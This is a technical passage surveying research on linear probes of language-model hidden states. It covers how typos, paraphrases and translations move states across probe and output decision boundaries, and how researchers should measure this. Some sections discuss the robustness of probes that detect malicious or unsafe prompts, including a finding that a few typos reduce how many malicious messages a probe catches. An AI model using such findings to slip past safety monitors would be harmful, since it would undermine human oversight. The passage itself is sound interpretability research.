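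When the edits are typos or rewordings, the obvious shortcut a probe could learn is the wording of the input. *Why2Speak* compares its probes with classifiers that see only word frequencies. If such a classifier separates the classes as well as the probe does, the probe's boundary may depend on vocabulary. Replacing a word with a synonym could then move the hidden state across the boundary without affecting anything the model uses to choose its answer.

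### Probes trained on different data

Passing these checks still doesn't determine a unique boundary. Yao and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe on two datasets of rhetorical questions, one from Twitter and one from Reddit, using hidden states from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on one dataset reached an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8 on the other. This transfer doesn't establish that both probes found the model's representation of rhetorical questions.

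However, the probes from the two datasets had quite different directions. Their cosine similarity was typically 0.2 to 0.4, an angle of roughly 66 to 78 degrees. The probes also differed in which questions they ranked as most rhetorical. Yao and colleagues compared the top 20% of examples under each probe and divided the number in both lists by the number in at least one. The result was often below 0.2, compared with about 0.11 for two random selections of 20%.

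The highest-scoring examples suggest that the two directions relied on different properties of the text, though both separated the classes. At one layer of Qwen3-32B, the difference-of-means direction from the Reddit data gave its highest scores to long passages in which rhetorical questions organise an argument. The Twitter direction gave high scores to short, exclamatory questions such as "Wait, what?", and its second-highest Reddit example was a real request for information. The top 1% of Reddit examples averaged 189 tokens when ranked by the Reddit direction and 126 when ranked by the Twitter direction.

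An edit can therefore cross one of these boundaries without crossing the other. Probes trained on data from the same source can also disagree. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* trained each of its probes on a different set of 500 comments from the same collection, and the probes had low cosine similarity with each other. A crossing found with a single probe could therefore be an accident of the training sample. A researcher can check this by refitting the probe on many random samples of the training questions and reporting how many of the resulting boundaries each edit crosses.

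### Moving the boundary and leaving the points alone

Dies and colleagues studied what happens when the labels change. They trained a maximum-margin probe on hidden states from sixteen open models to separate true statements from everything else, including false statements and two groups that are neither true nor false. Synthetic statements use invented names that no model can have seen, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Fictional statements make claims from well-known stories, such as one about the city of Bikini Bottom. A third group, noise, consisted of random vectors with the same average and spread as real hidden states.

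They then redefined "true" to include one of these groups, retrained the probe on the same hidden states, and counted how many of its predictions changed.

| Group newly counted as true | City locations | Medical uses | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Fictional | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Noise | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

In this experiment, retraining the probe moved the decision boundary, while the inputs and hidden states stayed the same. In the toy space, this is like replacing the hyperplane with the vertical line x = 2.5, which puts the state at (2, 1) on the other side. For word definitions, the new weight vector was often nearly perpendicular to the old one, and most of the flips (32.7 of 40.6 percentage points) went from true to not true.

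Dies and colleagues conclude that the models' separation of true from untrue is brittle in places, especially for unfamiliar statements that resemble facts. Synthetic statements had hidden states close to those of real true and false ones, while fictional statements formed a separate cluster that was easier to relabel. They argue that a robust boundary should survive the change of definition. But the retrained probe had to group invented claims with the true ones that the original probe had to separate them from, so a large rotation could be the right response to the new labels. The noise row also suggests that some flips reflect the fitting procedure, since random vectors have no meaning that a model could represent badly.

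The flip rates depended on the probe as well as the hidden states. With a difference-of-means probe, the fictional group caused the most flips, and word definitions went from the least stable subject to the most stable. Dies and colleagues regard this as an artefact, because class averages shift a lot when a distant cluster changes class.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) edited true and false statements with typos, punctuation noise, unusual word order and translation into French or Spanish. They trained new probes on each edited version, so both the hidden states and the decision boundary changed. For Llama 3.1 8B on simple statements, every type of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original text. The AUROC fell as the edited text became less like ordinary text, as measured by how poorly the model predicted it.

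Because they retrained the probes, a general shift in the hidden states can't explain the fall in probe performance. True and false statements had become harder to separate. But the experiment doesn't measure crossings, because if typos pushed every state the same way, a retrained probe could do as well as before even though many inputs had crossed the original boundary. A crossing test therefore has to keep the boundary learned from unedited inputs fixed. A second, retrained probe can check whether the classes are still separable after the edit.

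### A probe that missed a changed instruction

A low crossing rate can mean that the model's internal state is stable, but it can also mean that the probe doesn't respond to what the edit changed. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, found such a probe in π0.5, a robot-control model that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Their probe predicted how much of a task remained, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. It had no classes and so no boundary, but a probe with a boundary can have the same problem.

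On ordinary runs the probe explained 95% of the variance in the true values (R² = 0.95). The result also passed a control task, in which more flexible probes at the same layer did far better on the real labels than on shuffled ones. Then Bhardwaj and colleagues kept the images the same but changed the instruction, for example from putting a pear on the plate to putting an apple there. The robot in the images was now making no progress on the instructed task, but the probe's output hardly changed. They think the probe relied only on the images. The images and instructions always agreed in the training data, so a probe could do well using only one of them.

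To fix this, they ran the model on recorded scenes with swapped instructions, labelled those runs as having the whole task remaining, and trained a new probe at layer 10 instead of layer 0. The new probe gave readings near 1 for swapped instructions and still followed progress under the original ones, but its R² on ordinary runs fell to 0.33. The drop may come partly from the label, which only approximates progress because nobody performed the swapped task, and partly from layer 10, where progress was already harder to read.

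Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish weak decodability (the probe works on inputs like its training data) from strong decodability (it also responds correctly when the relevant part of the input changes). Neither implies that the model uses the probe's direction. When they pushed the layer-0 hidden state along the first probe's direction, far enough to change its reading by 0.2, the readings at later layers stayed the same and the robot's actions didn't move towards those of a later time step. They tried only one layer and one size of push.

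For language models, contrast edits such as "a young goose" provide the equivalent check. If none of them crosses the probe boundary, we can't conclude anything about the model from a low crossing rate for typos.

### A margin at every layer

All the tests so far use one layer and one kind of boundary. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, measured a prompt's position at every layer with three kinds. Their task was to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones, using the last prompt token of nine open models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. At each layer they computed three margins from the training data, each positive on the safe side:

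- **Centroid margin:** the distance from h to the average unsafe state minus its distance to the average safe state, ||h − μ⁻|| − ||h − μ⁺||.
- **Neighbour margin:** the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) from h to its 8 nearest unsafe training examples, minus the same average for its 8 nearest safe ones.
- **Linear margin:** the score w · z + b of a logistic regression, where z is the rescaled hidden state.

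The centroid margin is zero where h is equally far from the two averages. These points form a hyperplane halfway between the averages, the same one that a difference of means gives with a midway threshold. The neighbour margin's boundary can bend around local clusters. None of the three margins is a signed distance in the sense of the toy example. The linear margin, for instance, isn't divided by ||w||, so a margin of 2 can correspond to different distances from the boundary at different layers.

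Sim and Park summarised each kind of margin across the layers with 13 numbers, such as the final margin, the lowest margin and the share of layers where the margin was negative. A final logistic regression combined these numbers. They tested it first on prompts from the same seven benchmarks it had trained on, then on a whole benchmark held out from training. It did worst when the held-out benchmark was one of three collections of human-labelled and real user data.

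| Margin | AUROC, same benchmarks | AUROC, three hardest held out |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.883 | 0.837 |
| Neighbour | 0.942 | 0.789 |
| Linear | 0.950 | 0.825 |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.821 |

The linear boundary separated safe from unsafe text most sharply on familiar data but lost most of that separation on new data. Sim and Park also measured the gap between the safe and unsafe averages in units of the spread within each class. On the three hardest benchmarks, the linear margin kept 31% of its training gap, while the centroid margin kept about 95%. Edited text also differs from the probe's training data, though less than a new benchmark does, so an edit could cross an optimised boundary in a region where the boundary was never reliable.

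*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) gives mild support for the difference of means. It trained both kinds of probe on medical questions and tested them on the same facts written in other styles. The AUROCs were close in every style except "note", where the difference of means was ahead in all four models, by 0.07 on average. But the difference of means was less stable when Dies and colleagues changed the labels. Using both probes shows whether a crossing depends on the method.

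Measuring every layer also shows whether a crossing persists. Sim and Park did not compare clean and edited prompts, but they recorded the first layer at which a prompt's own margin turned negative. That feature and others describing the shape of the path were the least useful, with an AUROC of 0.851 on their own. Features for how far and how consistently a prompt lay on one side of the boundary reached 0.954, practically as good as all 39 features together. A clean and an edited input that are on opposite sides for most of the later layers are therefore better evidence of a change than a pair that differ in sign at one layer and agree at the next.

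## How far, and in which direction, an edit moves a hidden state

The crossing test uses only the part of a displacement that lies along the probe's weight vector w. The size of that part depends on how far the edit moves the hidden state and in which direction. Many studies report only the distance, or a similarity score that falls as the distance grows, so readers can easily mistake a short displacement for one that doesn't cross the boundary.

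### Size and angle

The size of a displacement is its length, ||h′ − h||. Hidden states are longer in some models and layers than in others, so the same size can be a large change in one place and a small one in another. Many studies therefore report the angle θ between the two states:

cos θ = (h · h′) / (||h|| ||h′||)

The angle ignores any change in length. In the toy space, the edit from (3, 1) to (1, 0) has size 2.24, about 70% of the clean state's own length of 3.16, but the angle between the two states is only 18°. If both states have the same length R, the angle determines the size:

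||h′ − h|| = 2R sin(θ/2)

A turn of 10° is then a displacement of 17% of R, and a turn of 30° is 52%.

David and colleagues measured the angle by which keyboard typos turn hidden states in three open models, using only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged. At the misspelt token, the hidden state turned by 43° to 56° on average and its length hardly changed, so the displacement was roughly 73% to 94% as long as the state. Ten tokens later, the angle was below 15% of its value at the typo.

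Many probes read the hidden state at the end of the message, so an edit's distance from the end matters a great deal. In Llama-3.1-8B, a typo ten tokens before the end turned that state by 4.7°. Replacing a final question mark with a full stop turned the state by 7.9°, and replacing it with a slash turned the state by 26.4°. The average angle between two different prompts was 34.6°, so the slash turned the state about three-quarters as far as an average change of prompt.

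How far an edit moves a hidden state also depends on the layer. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) adds typos to programming prompts and measures how far the last prompt token's hidden state moves in training checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2-7B. As training went on, the average displacement settled to a stable value in every layer shown except the last, where it grew. The same happened when only the division of the text into tokens changed. Measurements at the last layer may therefore lead to different conclusions about a model's robustness than measurements at the middle layers.

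### Why size alone doesn't decide a crossing

In the crossing test, an edit changes the signed distance by w · (h′ − h) / ||w||, since subtracting the clean score from the edited one removes the bias b. That change equals the size of the displacement times the cosine of φ, the angle between the displacement and w:

change in distance = ||h′ − h|| cos φ

A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so a displacement can't change the distance to the boundary by more than its own length. If the clean state is 12 units from the boundary, no displacement of length 10 can carry it across. If it is 3 units away, whether a displacement of length 10 carries it across depends on φ.

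In a space with thousands of dimensions, most directions are almost at right angles to w. If a hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, the squared cosines between any displacement and 4,096 mutually perpendicular axes, one of them along w, add up to 1. A random displacement is equally likely to point in any direction, so its squared cosine with w averages 1/4,096, and a typical cosine is 1/64. A random displacement of length 10 therefore changes the signed distance by about 10/64, or 0.16, as much as a displacement of length 0.16 pointing straight at the boundary.

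Random displacements are a useful baseline, even though edits don't produce them, since each layer computes its output from the text. For example, if the displacements caused by typos had a cosine of 0.1 with w, that would be small in absolute terms but more than six times what chance would give.

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared displacements of equal size in a small Pythia model. They either rotated each hidden state in a random direction, keeping its length, or rescaled it, keeping its direction. At size 1, for states about 15 to 25 long, rotation raised the model's prediction error by 0.368 and rescaling raised it by 0.009, a ratio of about 43. At size 5 the ratio was 5.4. One likely reason for the difference is that each layer normalises a state before using it, which removes most of a change in length.

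Both displacements had size 5 at layer 8, but by the last layer the rotated states were 123.8 away from the originals and the rescaled states were 38.9 away. Vardhan and Teja repeated the push at every layer from 8 to 15, so this growth includes the extra pushes as well as any amplification by the network.

Rescaling did more harm than rotation on a test of subject–verb agreement ("the dogs run" against "the dogs runs"). Size-5 rescaling lowered accuracy by 20.4 percentage points, and rotation of the same size lowered it by 1.6. The results also differed in models that use RMSNorm, a simpler kind of normalisation found in the Llama and Qwen families, so the ratio of 43 may not carry over to those models. The experiment still shows that displacements of equal size can have very different effects.

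*The Dialect Tax* (2026) compares questions in Standard American English with rewritten versions, including some in African American English. For each type of rewrite, it reports the cosine similarity between the original and rewritten last-layer hidden states, and the change in accuracy. Among rewrites that kept the meaning, the African American English versions had the hidden states most similar to the originals and the lowest accuracy. But the similarity scores average over all the tokens in a text, so they could hide a large change at the one position that determines the answer.

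### Gain, and the parts along and across

A displacement changes as it passes through the network. Hu and colleagues measure the change over a block of layers with a ratio called the gain. Let δ_a be the displacement of the last prompt token's state entering the block and δ_b the displacement leaving it:

gain = ||δ_b|| / ||δ_a||

The clean and edited runs have moved closer together if the gain is below 1, and apart if it is above 1. The same layers can give a different gain for another pair of runs. A gain above 1 doesn't have to come from amplifying δ_a, because the layers also bring in information from other tokens, which the edit may have changed.

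The gain hides the direction of the change. To recover it, Hu and colleagues split the later displacement into a part along the earlier one and a part across it. Each layer adds its output to the state, so the later displacement is the earlier one plus whatever the block added differently in the two runs. Call that difference u:

u = δ_b − δ_a

The share of u that lies along δ_a is

q = (u · δ_a) / ||δ_a||²

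The rest, r = u − q δ_a, is at right angles to δ_a. Substituting u back in gives

δ_b = (1 + q) δ_a + r

The two terms are perpendicular, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the squared length of δ_b:

||δ_b||² = (1 + q)² ||δ_a||² + ||r||²

Dividing by ||δ_a||² and writing ρ for ||r|| / ||δ_a|| gives the identity

gain² = (1 + q)² + ρ²

Suppose an edit produces the displacement δ_a = (2, 0) before a block and δ_b = (1, 2) after it. Then u = (−1, 2), q = −2/4 = −0.5, r = (0, 2) and ρ = 1. The squared gain is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so the gain is about 1.12. The block halved the displacement along its original direction but added a component at right angles to it, so the total length grew.

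Another edit might have the same δ_a but leave the block with δ_b = (1, −2). It has the same q, ρ and gain. With the weight vector w = (3, 4), which has length 5, the displacement (1, 2) changes the signed distance by (3 + 8)/5 = 2.2, and (1, −2) changes it by (3 − 8)/5 = −1. If the clean state after the block lies 0.5 on the positive side, (1, 2) moves it further from the boundary, to 2.7, while (1, −2) moves it across the boundary, to −0.5. The same calculation applies to the output boundary at the end of the network, where w is the difference between the weight vectors of the two competing answers.

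Hu and colleagues prove more generally that if ρ is above zero, the across part can point in any direction perpendicular to δ_a without changing the gain. Reversing the across part flips the sign of its contribution to a readout, meaning any score calculated from the state with a weight vector. The proof doesn't show that this matters in real models. They tested that separately by swapping directions during a run.

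They found that failures differ from successes mainly in the across part. They compared correctly and wrongly answered rewrites of the same question, using questions for which Qwen3-32B produced both. The table gives the average difference, failed minus successful, for 54 questions.

| Layers | Difference in gain² | Difference in ρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 48 to 50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 50 to 52 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
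| 52 to 54 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 54 to 56 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

Between layers 52 and 54, about 87% of the extra squared gain in failed rewrites was perpendicular to the earlier displacement. In 38 pairs that Hu and colleagues matched for prompt length and incoming displacement size, the figure was 88%. These percentages are ratios of averages and don't measure how much of the failure the perpendicular part caused. The pattern disappeared in the next block, so displacements don't simply keep growing until the answer changes. Layers 52 to 54 had stood out in an earlier analysis of the same questions, so the contrast there may be weaker on new ones.

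### Different measures rank edits differently

If size were a good summary of an edit's effect, different measures would rank edits in roughly the same order. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six kinds of edit on 300 Wikipedia passages, using four sizes of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, and two small Qwen models.

The effect on the output was measured in two ways. Output divergence is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the text generated from the clean input into the text generated from the edited one, divided by the length of the longer text. Negative log-likelihood is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so higher values mean worse predictions. The table shows results for the smallest GPT-2 at an editing rate of 30%. On clean text, its negative log-likelihood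 was 3.92.

| Edit | Output divergence | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.02 |

Random characters changed the generated text most, but random tokens lowered the likelihood most. Part of that drop probably comes from the edited text itself, since random tokens are hard to predict even for a model that is robust to them. The editing rates also aren't equivalent, because replacing 30% of characters damages about five in six five-letter words, while replacing 30% of tokens leaves most words intact.

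Chan and colleagues also applied two measures to the hidden states. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of states and equals 1 if they have the same arrangement, even if one set is rotated or uniformly rescaled. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the states vary locally, estimated from each state's distances to its two nearest neighbours. Random characters and typos changed the hidden states most as measured by CKA, while shuffling changed them little. Random tokens increased the estimated intrinsic dimension most, while random characters and typos lowered it in early layers.

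Edits that change the number of tokens cause a problem for CKA. If a typo splits one word into two tokens, every later token moves along by one position. Chan and colleagues cut all texts to 128 tokens so that the sets had equal size, but the 50th state in one set may belong to a different word from the 50th in the other. Low similarity for typos therefore reflects both a real change in the states and this misalignment. Shuffling and random tokens don't have this problem because they keep the token count the same. Comparing only the last token also avoids it, but covers only one position.

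Random tokens and words changed the intrinsic dimension more in the GPT-2 models than in the Qwen models, but raised the negative log-likelihood less. Ranking models by how much their hidden states change could therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by how much their predictions worsen.

The choice of replacement mattered as well as the amount of text replaced. Chan and colleagues replaced tokens at the same positions with either random tokens or tokens that an algorithm had picked to raise the model's error. At a 30% replacement rate, the picked tokens raised the negative log-likelihood of the smallest GPT-2 to 11.0, and the random ones raised it to 8.5.

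### A typo has its own direction

The common shift that Lee and Lee found for Korean typos comes from comparing average hidden states. For each model, they chose the layer where misspelt and clean inputs differed most, then defined two directions from the averages μ of three groups:

d_wrong = μ(clean, answered wrongly) − μ(clean, answered correctly)

d_typo = μ(misspelt) − μ(clean, answered correctly)

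In a plot of the hidden states, the horizontal axis was d_wrong and the vertical axis was the part of d_typo at right angles to it. The states of misspelt inputs moved upwards, whether the model's answer was right or wrong. If typos caused errors simply by pushing states towards the region of ordinary wrong answers, these states would have moved mainly sideways.

The way the plot is built guarantees some of this. The vertical axis comes from the misspelt inputs, so the average misspelt input has to lie higher on it than the average clean input that the model answered correctly. The informative result is that misspelt inputs moved up whether the model answered them correctly or not. Typos could still cause a smaller sideways shift, and that shift could be what changes the answers.

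Lee and Lee measured how far each type of typo moved the hidden states by dividing the squared distance between the clean and misspelt averages by the total variance within the two groups. The table shows this separation next to the loss of accuracy on Korean exam questions. The accuracy column averages their results over four models and five typo rates.

| Typo | Separation of hidden states | Accuracy lost (points) |
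|---|---|---|
| Letters swapped within a syllable | 0.164 | 4.2 |
| Letter repeated | 0.078 | 1.4 |
| Letter replaced by one on a nearby key | 0.058 | 3.3 |
| Final consonant dropped | 0.052 | 3.8 |
| Space removed | 0.009 | 0.2 |

Removing spaces barely moved the hidden states or lowered accuracy, while swapping letters moved the states furthest and lowered accuracy most. Repeating letters moved the states further than replacing letters or dropping consonants did, but lowered accuracy less than half as much. This may be because a repeated letter leaves an obvious stray symbol next to an intact syllable, while a replaced letter or dropped consonant often produces a different valid syllable.

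The distance between the averages is small compared with the total spread of the states, only about 0.4 times as large even for swapped letters. Probes could still recognise the swaps with AUROCs between 0.97 and 0.99, because the total spread adds up variation in thousands of dimensions and a probe needs only the direction in which the groups differ. Detection was harder with fewer typos. At the lowest rate, 5% of syllables, the AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.85, depending on the model, and at 25% it was at least 0.98.

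Studies of boundary crossings need a control for this kind of shift. If the typo direction has a large component along a probe's w, many misspelt inputs will cross the boundary because they contain typos, even when the model still answers them correctly. Studies can detect this by computing the cosine between w and the average displacement of correctly answered misspelt inputs.

### Crossings, outdated probes and overlapping classes

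A crossing means that an edit moved one input's hidden state across a fixed boundary. If many edited inputs cross, or the probe classifies edited text badly, the boundary may be in the wrong place for edited text, or the classes may overlap so much after editing that no boundary separates them well. Retraining the probe can fix a misplaced boundary but not overlapping classes.

The four training points used earlier show the difference. The positive points are (2, 1) and (1, 2), the negative points are (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the maximum-margin boundary is w = (1, 1) with b = −2. Here are three possible effects of an edit:

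- All four points move by (−1, −1). Both positive points now have a score of −1, so both cross. They still score above the negative points, so the AUROC stays at 1, and changing b to 0 repairs the classification.
- The positive points move to (2, −1) and (1, −1), and the negative points stay put. The positive scores are −1 and −2, and so are the negative ones. The AUROC is 0.5, but the vertical line x = 0.5 separates the classes perfectly.
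- The positive points move onto (0, 0) and (0, 1), where the negative points already are. No boundary can separate them.

To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs the original probe's AUROC on edited text and the AUROC of a probe retrained on edited text.

| What the edit did | Original probe's AUROC | Retrained probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Moved a few states across | High | High |
| Shifted all states together | High, despite many crossings | High |
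| Changed the separating direction | Low | High |
| Made the classes overlap | Low | Low |

David and colleagues tested a probe for malicious messages, and the result was close to the case of a common shift. When they added about three small typing errors to each message, the AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. But at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless messages, the share of malicious messages caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Moving the threshold could not restore the original performance, because malicious messages shifted towards the harmless side more than harmless ones shifted the other way.

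The information was still available a few tokens later. When David and colleagues appended a short fixed text to each message and probed the hidden state there, the loss shrank from 12 percentage points to 0.6. Adding misspelt messages to the probe's training data left a loss of 3.7 points. So when an edit is near the end of a prompt, a probe may fail at the last token because of a local disturbance that the model soon recovers from.

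### A probe that failed on paraphrases

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports a much larger drop. It compares two versions of each of five open models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one trained further on correct answers to questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. A linear probe trained to tell which version had produced a hidden state had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions in every model.

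Zolfaghari then reworded 106 held-out questions by replacing words, restructuring sentences, or translating the questions into another language and back, and applied the same probe direction. All three methods gave AUROCs close to chance, from 0.52–0.53 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.58–0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depended heavily on the surface wording of the training questions.

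That conclusion is hard to reconcile with another of the study's results. In four of the five models, the probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.99 on MMLU, a different set of questions. A direction tied to the wording of its training questions should have failed there too. The amount of rewording also made almost no difference, although swapping a few words changes a question much less than restructuring it.

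Differences in model training may explain the discrepancy. Zolfaghari had lost the original computing set-up, and the models for the paraphrase test may have had different training settings from those in the main experiment. The probe separates two trained models, so a change in their training could move the separating direction even if the wording stayed the same. In a control experiment, probes also distinguished two models trained on data unrelated to honesty, with AUROCs of about 0.99 or higher. Running the original wordings through the models from the paraphrase test would show how much of the drop came from the wording.

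Even if the wording caused the fixed probe's low score, the score alone can't show whether the classes now overlap or are still separable along a new direction. Testing this would require retraining the probe on the paraphrases.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a much smaller effect for a probe that separates correct from incorrect answers in Qwen2-7B. The probe was trained on the original answers and had an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. The rewordings used fixed templates, such as "To be precise, [answer]", that kept every word of the answer, so the test covers a far narrower range of edits than Zolfaghari's.

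### Classes that become harder to separate

Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on the edited text, so an outdated boundary can't explain the fall in AUROC they found. Retraining matters because an old probe can fail on edited text even when the model still separates true from false. They cite earlier work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that truth probes failed on negated versions of their training statements. Probes retrained on the negated statements did as well as on the originals.

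With typos, added punctuation and unusual word order, by contrast, even retrained probes did worse. To put the edits on one scale, Haller and colleagues measured each version's average perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. They then fitted a straight line to AUROC against perplexity. A more negative slope means that separation fell faster as perplexity rose. The table gives the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B with a linear probe and with a small neural network probe.

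| Dataset | Linear probe | Neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|
| True-False (simple statements) | −0.46 | −0.43 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −0.42 | −0.46 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | −0.87 | −0.77 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | −1.89 | −1.76 |

The slopes are on a rescaled axis, so they can be compared with each other but don't translate directly into lost AUROC. Separation fell about four times as fast on MMLU as on the simple statements. The neural network lost separation about as fast as the linear probe, even though it could draw curved boundaries, so the classes had not just become separable by a curved boundary instead of a flat one.

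Haller and colleagues found the same pattern without a trained probe. They asked the model whether each statement was correct and compared the probabilities of its two possible answers. The slopes were −0.64 on the simple statements and −1.95 on MMLU.

Larger models were not more robust by this measure. Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest slopes of the ten models on all four datasets, with both kinds of probe. Gemma 3 4B appeared to be the most robust, but its linear-probe slopes were exactly zero on every dataset, and a probe stuck at chance would also produce slopes of zero. Translation into French or Spanish was an exception to the link with perplexity, because it lowered the AUROC sharply without making the text less predictable for the model.

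Haller and colleagues also checked whether hidden states are more stable for questions the model gets right, using only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in their original form. The AUROC was higher on these questions than on the full set, but it fell at least as fast with increasing perplexity. With the neural-network probe, the slope was −0.67 for the correctly answered questions and −0.53 for all of them. A correct answer to the original wording is therefore no sign that the separation will survive an edit. The comparison doesn't show that the model answered the edited questions wrongly.

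A retrained probe's low AUROC shows that the classes were hard to separate at one layer and one token, with a limited number of examples. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer on the original text and kept it for the edited versions, so information that typos had pushed to a later layer would look lost. They also read the last token of each statement, where a nearby typo does the most damage. Refitting the probe at every layer, and reading the state a few tokens after the statement ends, would show whether the separation had disappeared or moved to another layer or token.

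## Boundaries the model itself uses

The crossing test relies on a probe boundary, but the model has its own output boundary. Researchers can read this boundary from the model's weights at the last layer, while at earlier layers they have to find it by changing hidden states and watching the output.

### The flat boundary at the last layer

Each logit is u · h, where u is the token's unembedding vector and h is the normalised final hidden state. The gap between the logits of two one-token answers is therefore (u₁ − u₂) · h, which is the score of a linear classifier with w = u₁ − u₂ and b = 0. In a toy model with u₁ = (4, 5) and u₂ = (1, 1), w = (3, 4). A clean state h = (1, −0.5) gives logits of 1.5 and 0.5, a gap of 1. An edited state h′ = (0.5, −0.5) gives −0.5 and 0, a gap of −0.5, so the answer flips and the signed distance to the boundary goes from 0.2 to −0.1. If these are the only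 two possible answers, the output flips exactly when the state crosses this boundary, which is not guaranteed for a probe's boundary.

When a model chooses among more than two answers, only part of each pairwise hyperplane belongs to the decision boundary. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu et al., 2025) describes the full boundary as the union of the pairwise ones, each restricted to where the two tied answers score higher than all the others. Options A to D have six pairwise hyperplanes. If A and B both have logits near 13 and C has 14, an edit can move the hidden state across the A–B hyperplane while C remains the answer.

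In a longer network, the layers after layer 15 compute the gap as some function G(h) of the last token's state h at layer 15. The output boundary at that layer is the set of states where G(h) = 0. This boundary is usually curved, and it varies from prompt to prompt because the later layers also read the hidden states of the other tokens. A clean and an edited input can therefore have different output boundaries at layer 15, though they share one at the last layer. A linear probe applies the same hyperplane to both inputs.

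A probe can fit its data perfectly while using a feature that has no effect on G. Suppose a model answers A when its layer-15 state is (2, 2) or (3, 3) and B when it is (0, 0) or (−1, −1), and the remaining layers use only the first number, with G = x − 1. A probe with w = (0, 1) and b = −1 uses only the second number and classifies all four states correctly. Moving (2, 2) to (2, 0) crosses the probe's boundary but leaves G at 1, so the model still answers A. Moving (2, 2) to (0, 2) changes the answer to B but leaves the probe's score at 1.

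### When the answer words make a poor boundary

A model's own boundary can also separate its hidden states poorly. In few-shot classification, the prompt contains some labelled examples followed by a new text, and the model predicts whichever label word, such as "positive" or "negative", has the higher logit. The output vectors of the two words determine the boundary, and the difference between these vectors may not point in the direction that separates the hidden states of positive and negative texts.

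*Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) plots the final hidden states of OPT-2.7B, an older open model from Meta, in two dimensions for 2,048 prompts about restaurant reviews, each containing eight examples. The boundary defined by the label words separates the classes poorly in this plot, and a line midway between the two class averages separates them better.

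Earlier corrections adjusted the label probabilities with a formula of the form p′ = A·p + B. Changing B shifts the boundary without turning it. Changing A turns it, but w can only point somewhere between u₊ and −u₋, the vector of "positive" and the reversed vector of "negative". If the classes separate in another direction, no choice of A and B can align w with it.

The proposed alternative ignores the label words' vectors. It takes 16 labelled prompts per class, averages their final hidden states for each label, and gives a new prompt the label of the nearest average. With two labels, this is the difference-of-means boundary with the threshold halfway between the two averages. Across six models and ten datasets, its macro F1 (a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, averaged over the classes) was about 20% higher than that of the strongest competing method. The competing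 methods had the same number of labelled prompts, so extra data doesn't explain the gain. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest has 34 billion parameters.

The two boundaries differed more as the number of examples in the prompt grew. For each boundary, the study projected the hidden states onto w and measured how much the two classes overlapped. As examples were added, the overlap fell for the class averages but stayed high for the label words. The examples therefore made the hidden states easier to separate, but the label words did not become any better at separating them.

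The hidden state may therefore still encode the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. An edit could flip the output by moving the state a little along u₊ − u₋, even if the state stays well inside the correct cluster. An edit can also move the state out of its cluster without changing the answer.

### Why flips gather near ties

An edit flips an answer only if it lowers the answer margin by more than its original value. The clean swan question had a margin of 1.1, and the typo lowered it by 1.5. If the clean margin had been 2, the same drop would not have changed the answer.

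*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) tests a formula that predicts how many answers a small disturbance will flip. Felicio disturbed the model rather than its input. Most of the disturbances compressed the model by storing its weights with fewer bits, deleting some weights or removing layers. One method instead compressed the stored results for earlier tokens. The study covers 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. A next-token prediction counts as flipped if the original and the copy give different top tokens for the same text.

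The formula follows from counting predictions near a tie. Suppose that, close to zero, 10% of predictions fall in each unit of margin. A disturbance that lowers every margin by 0.2 flips all the predictions with margins between 0 and 0.2, which is 2% of them. If half the changes raise the margin instead, only 1% flip. In general,

flip rate ≈ ρ₀ × (average size of the margin change) / 2

where ρ₀ is the density of margins at zero. The flip rate is thus proportional both to the number of near-ties and to the size of the disturbance.

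The formula has no fitted constant, yet the typical ratio of observed to predicted flips was between 0.93 and 1.09 on each of the five text collections. Felicio left out exact ties, which come from rounding. The assumption about direction also held, since compression lowered the margin in a median of 50.4% of predictions near a tie.

The formula fails for large disturbances. When Felicio stored weights with only 2 bits, 94% to 100% of predictions flipped, and the density near zero no longer mattered. The formula also compares only the top two tokens, so it misses flips in which a third token overtakes both.

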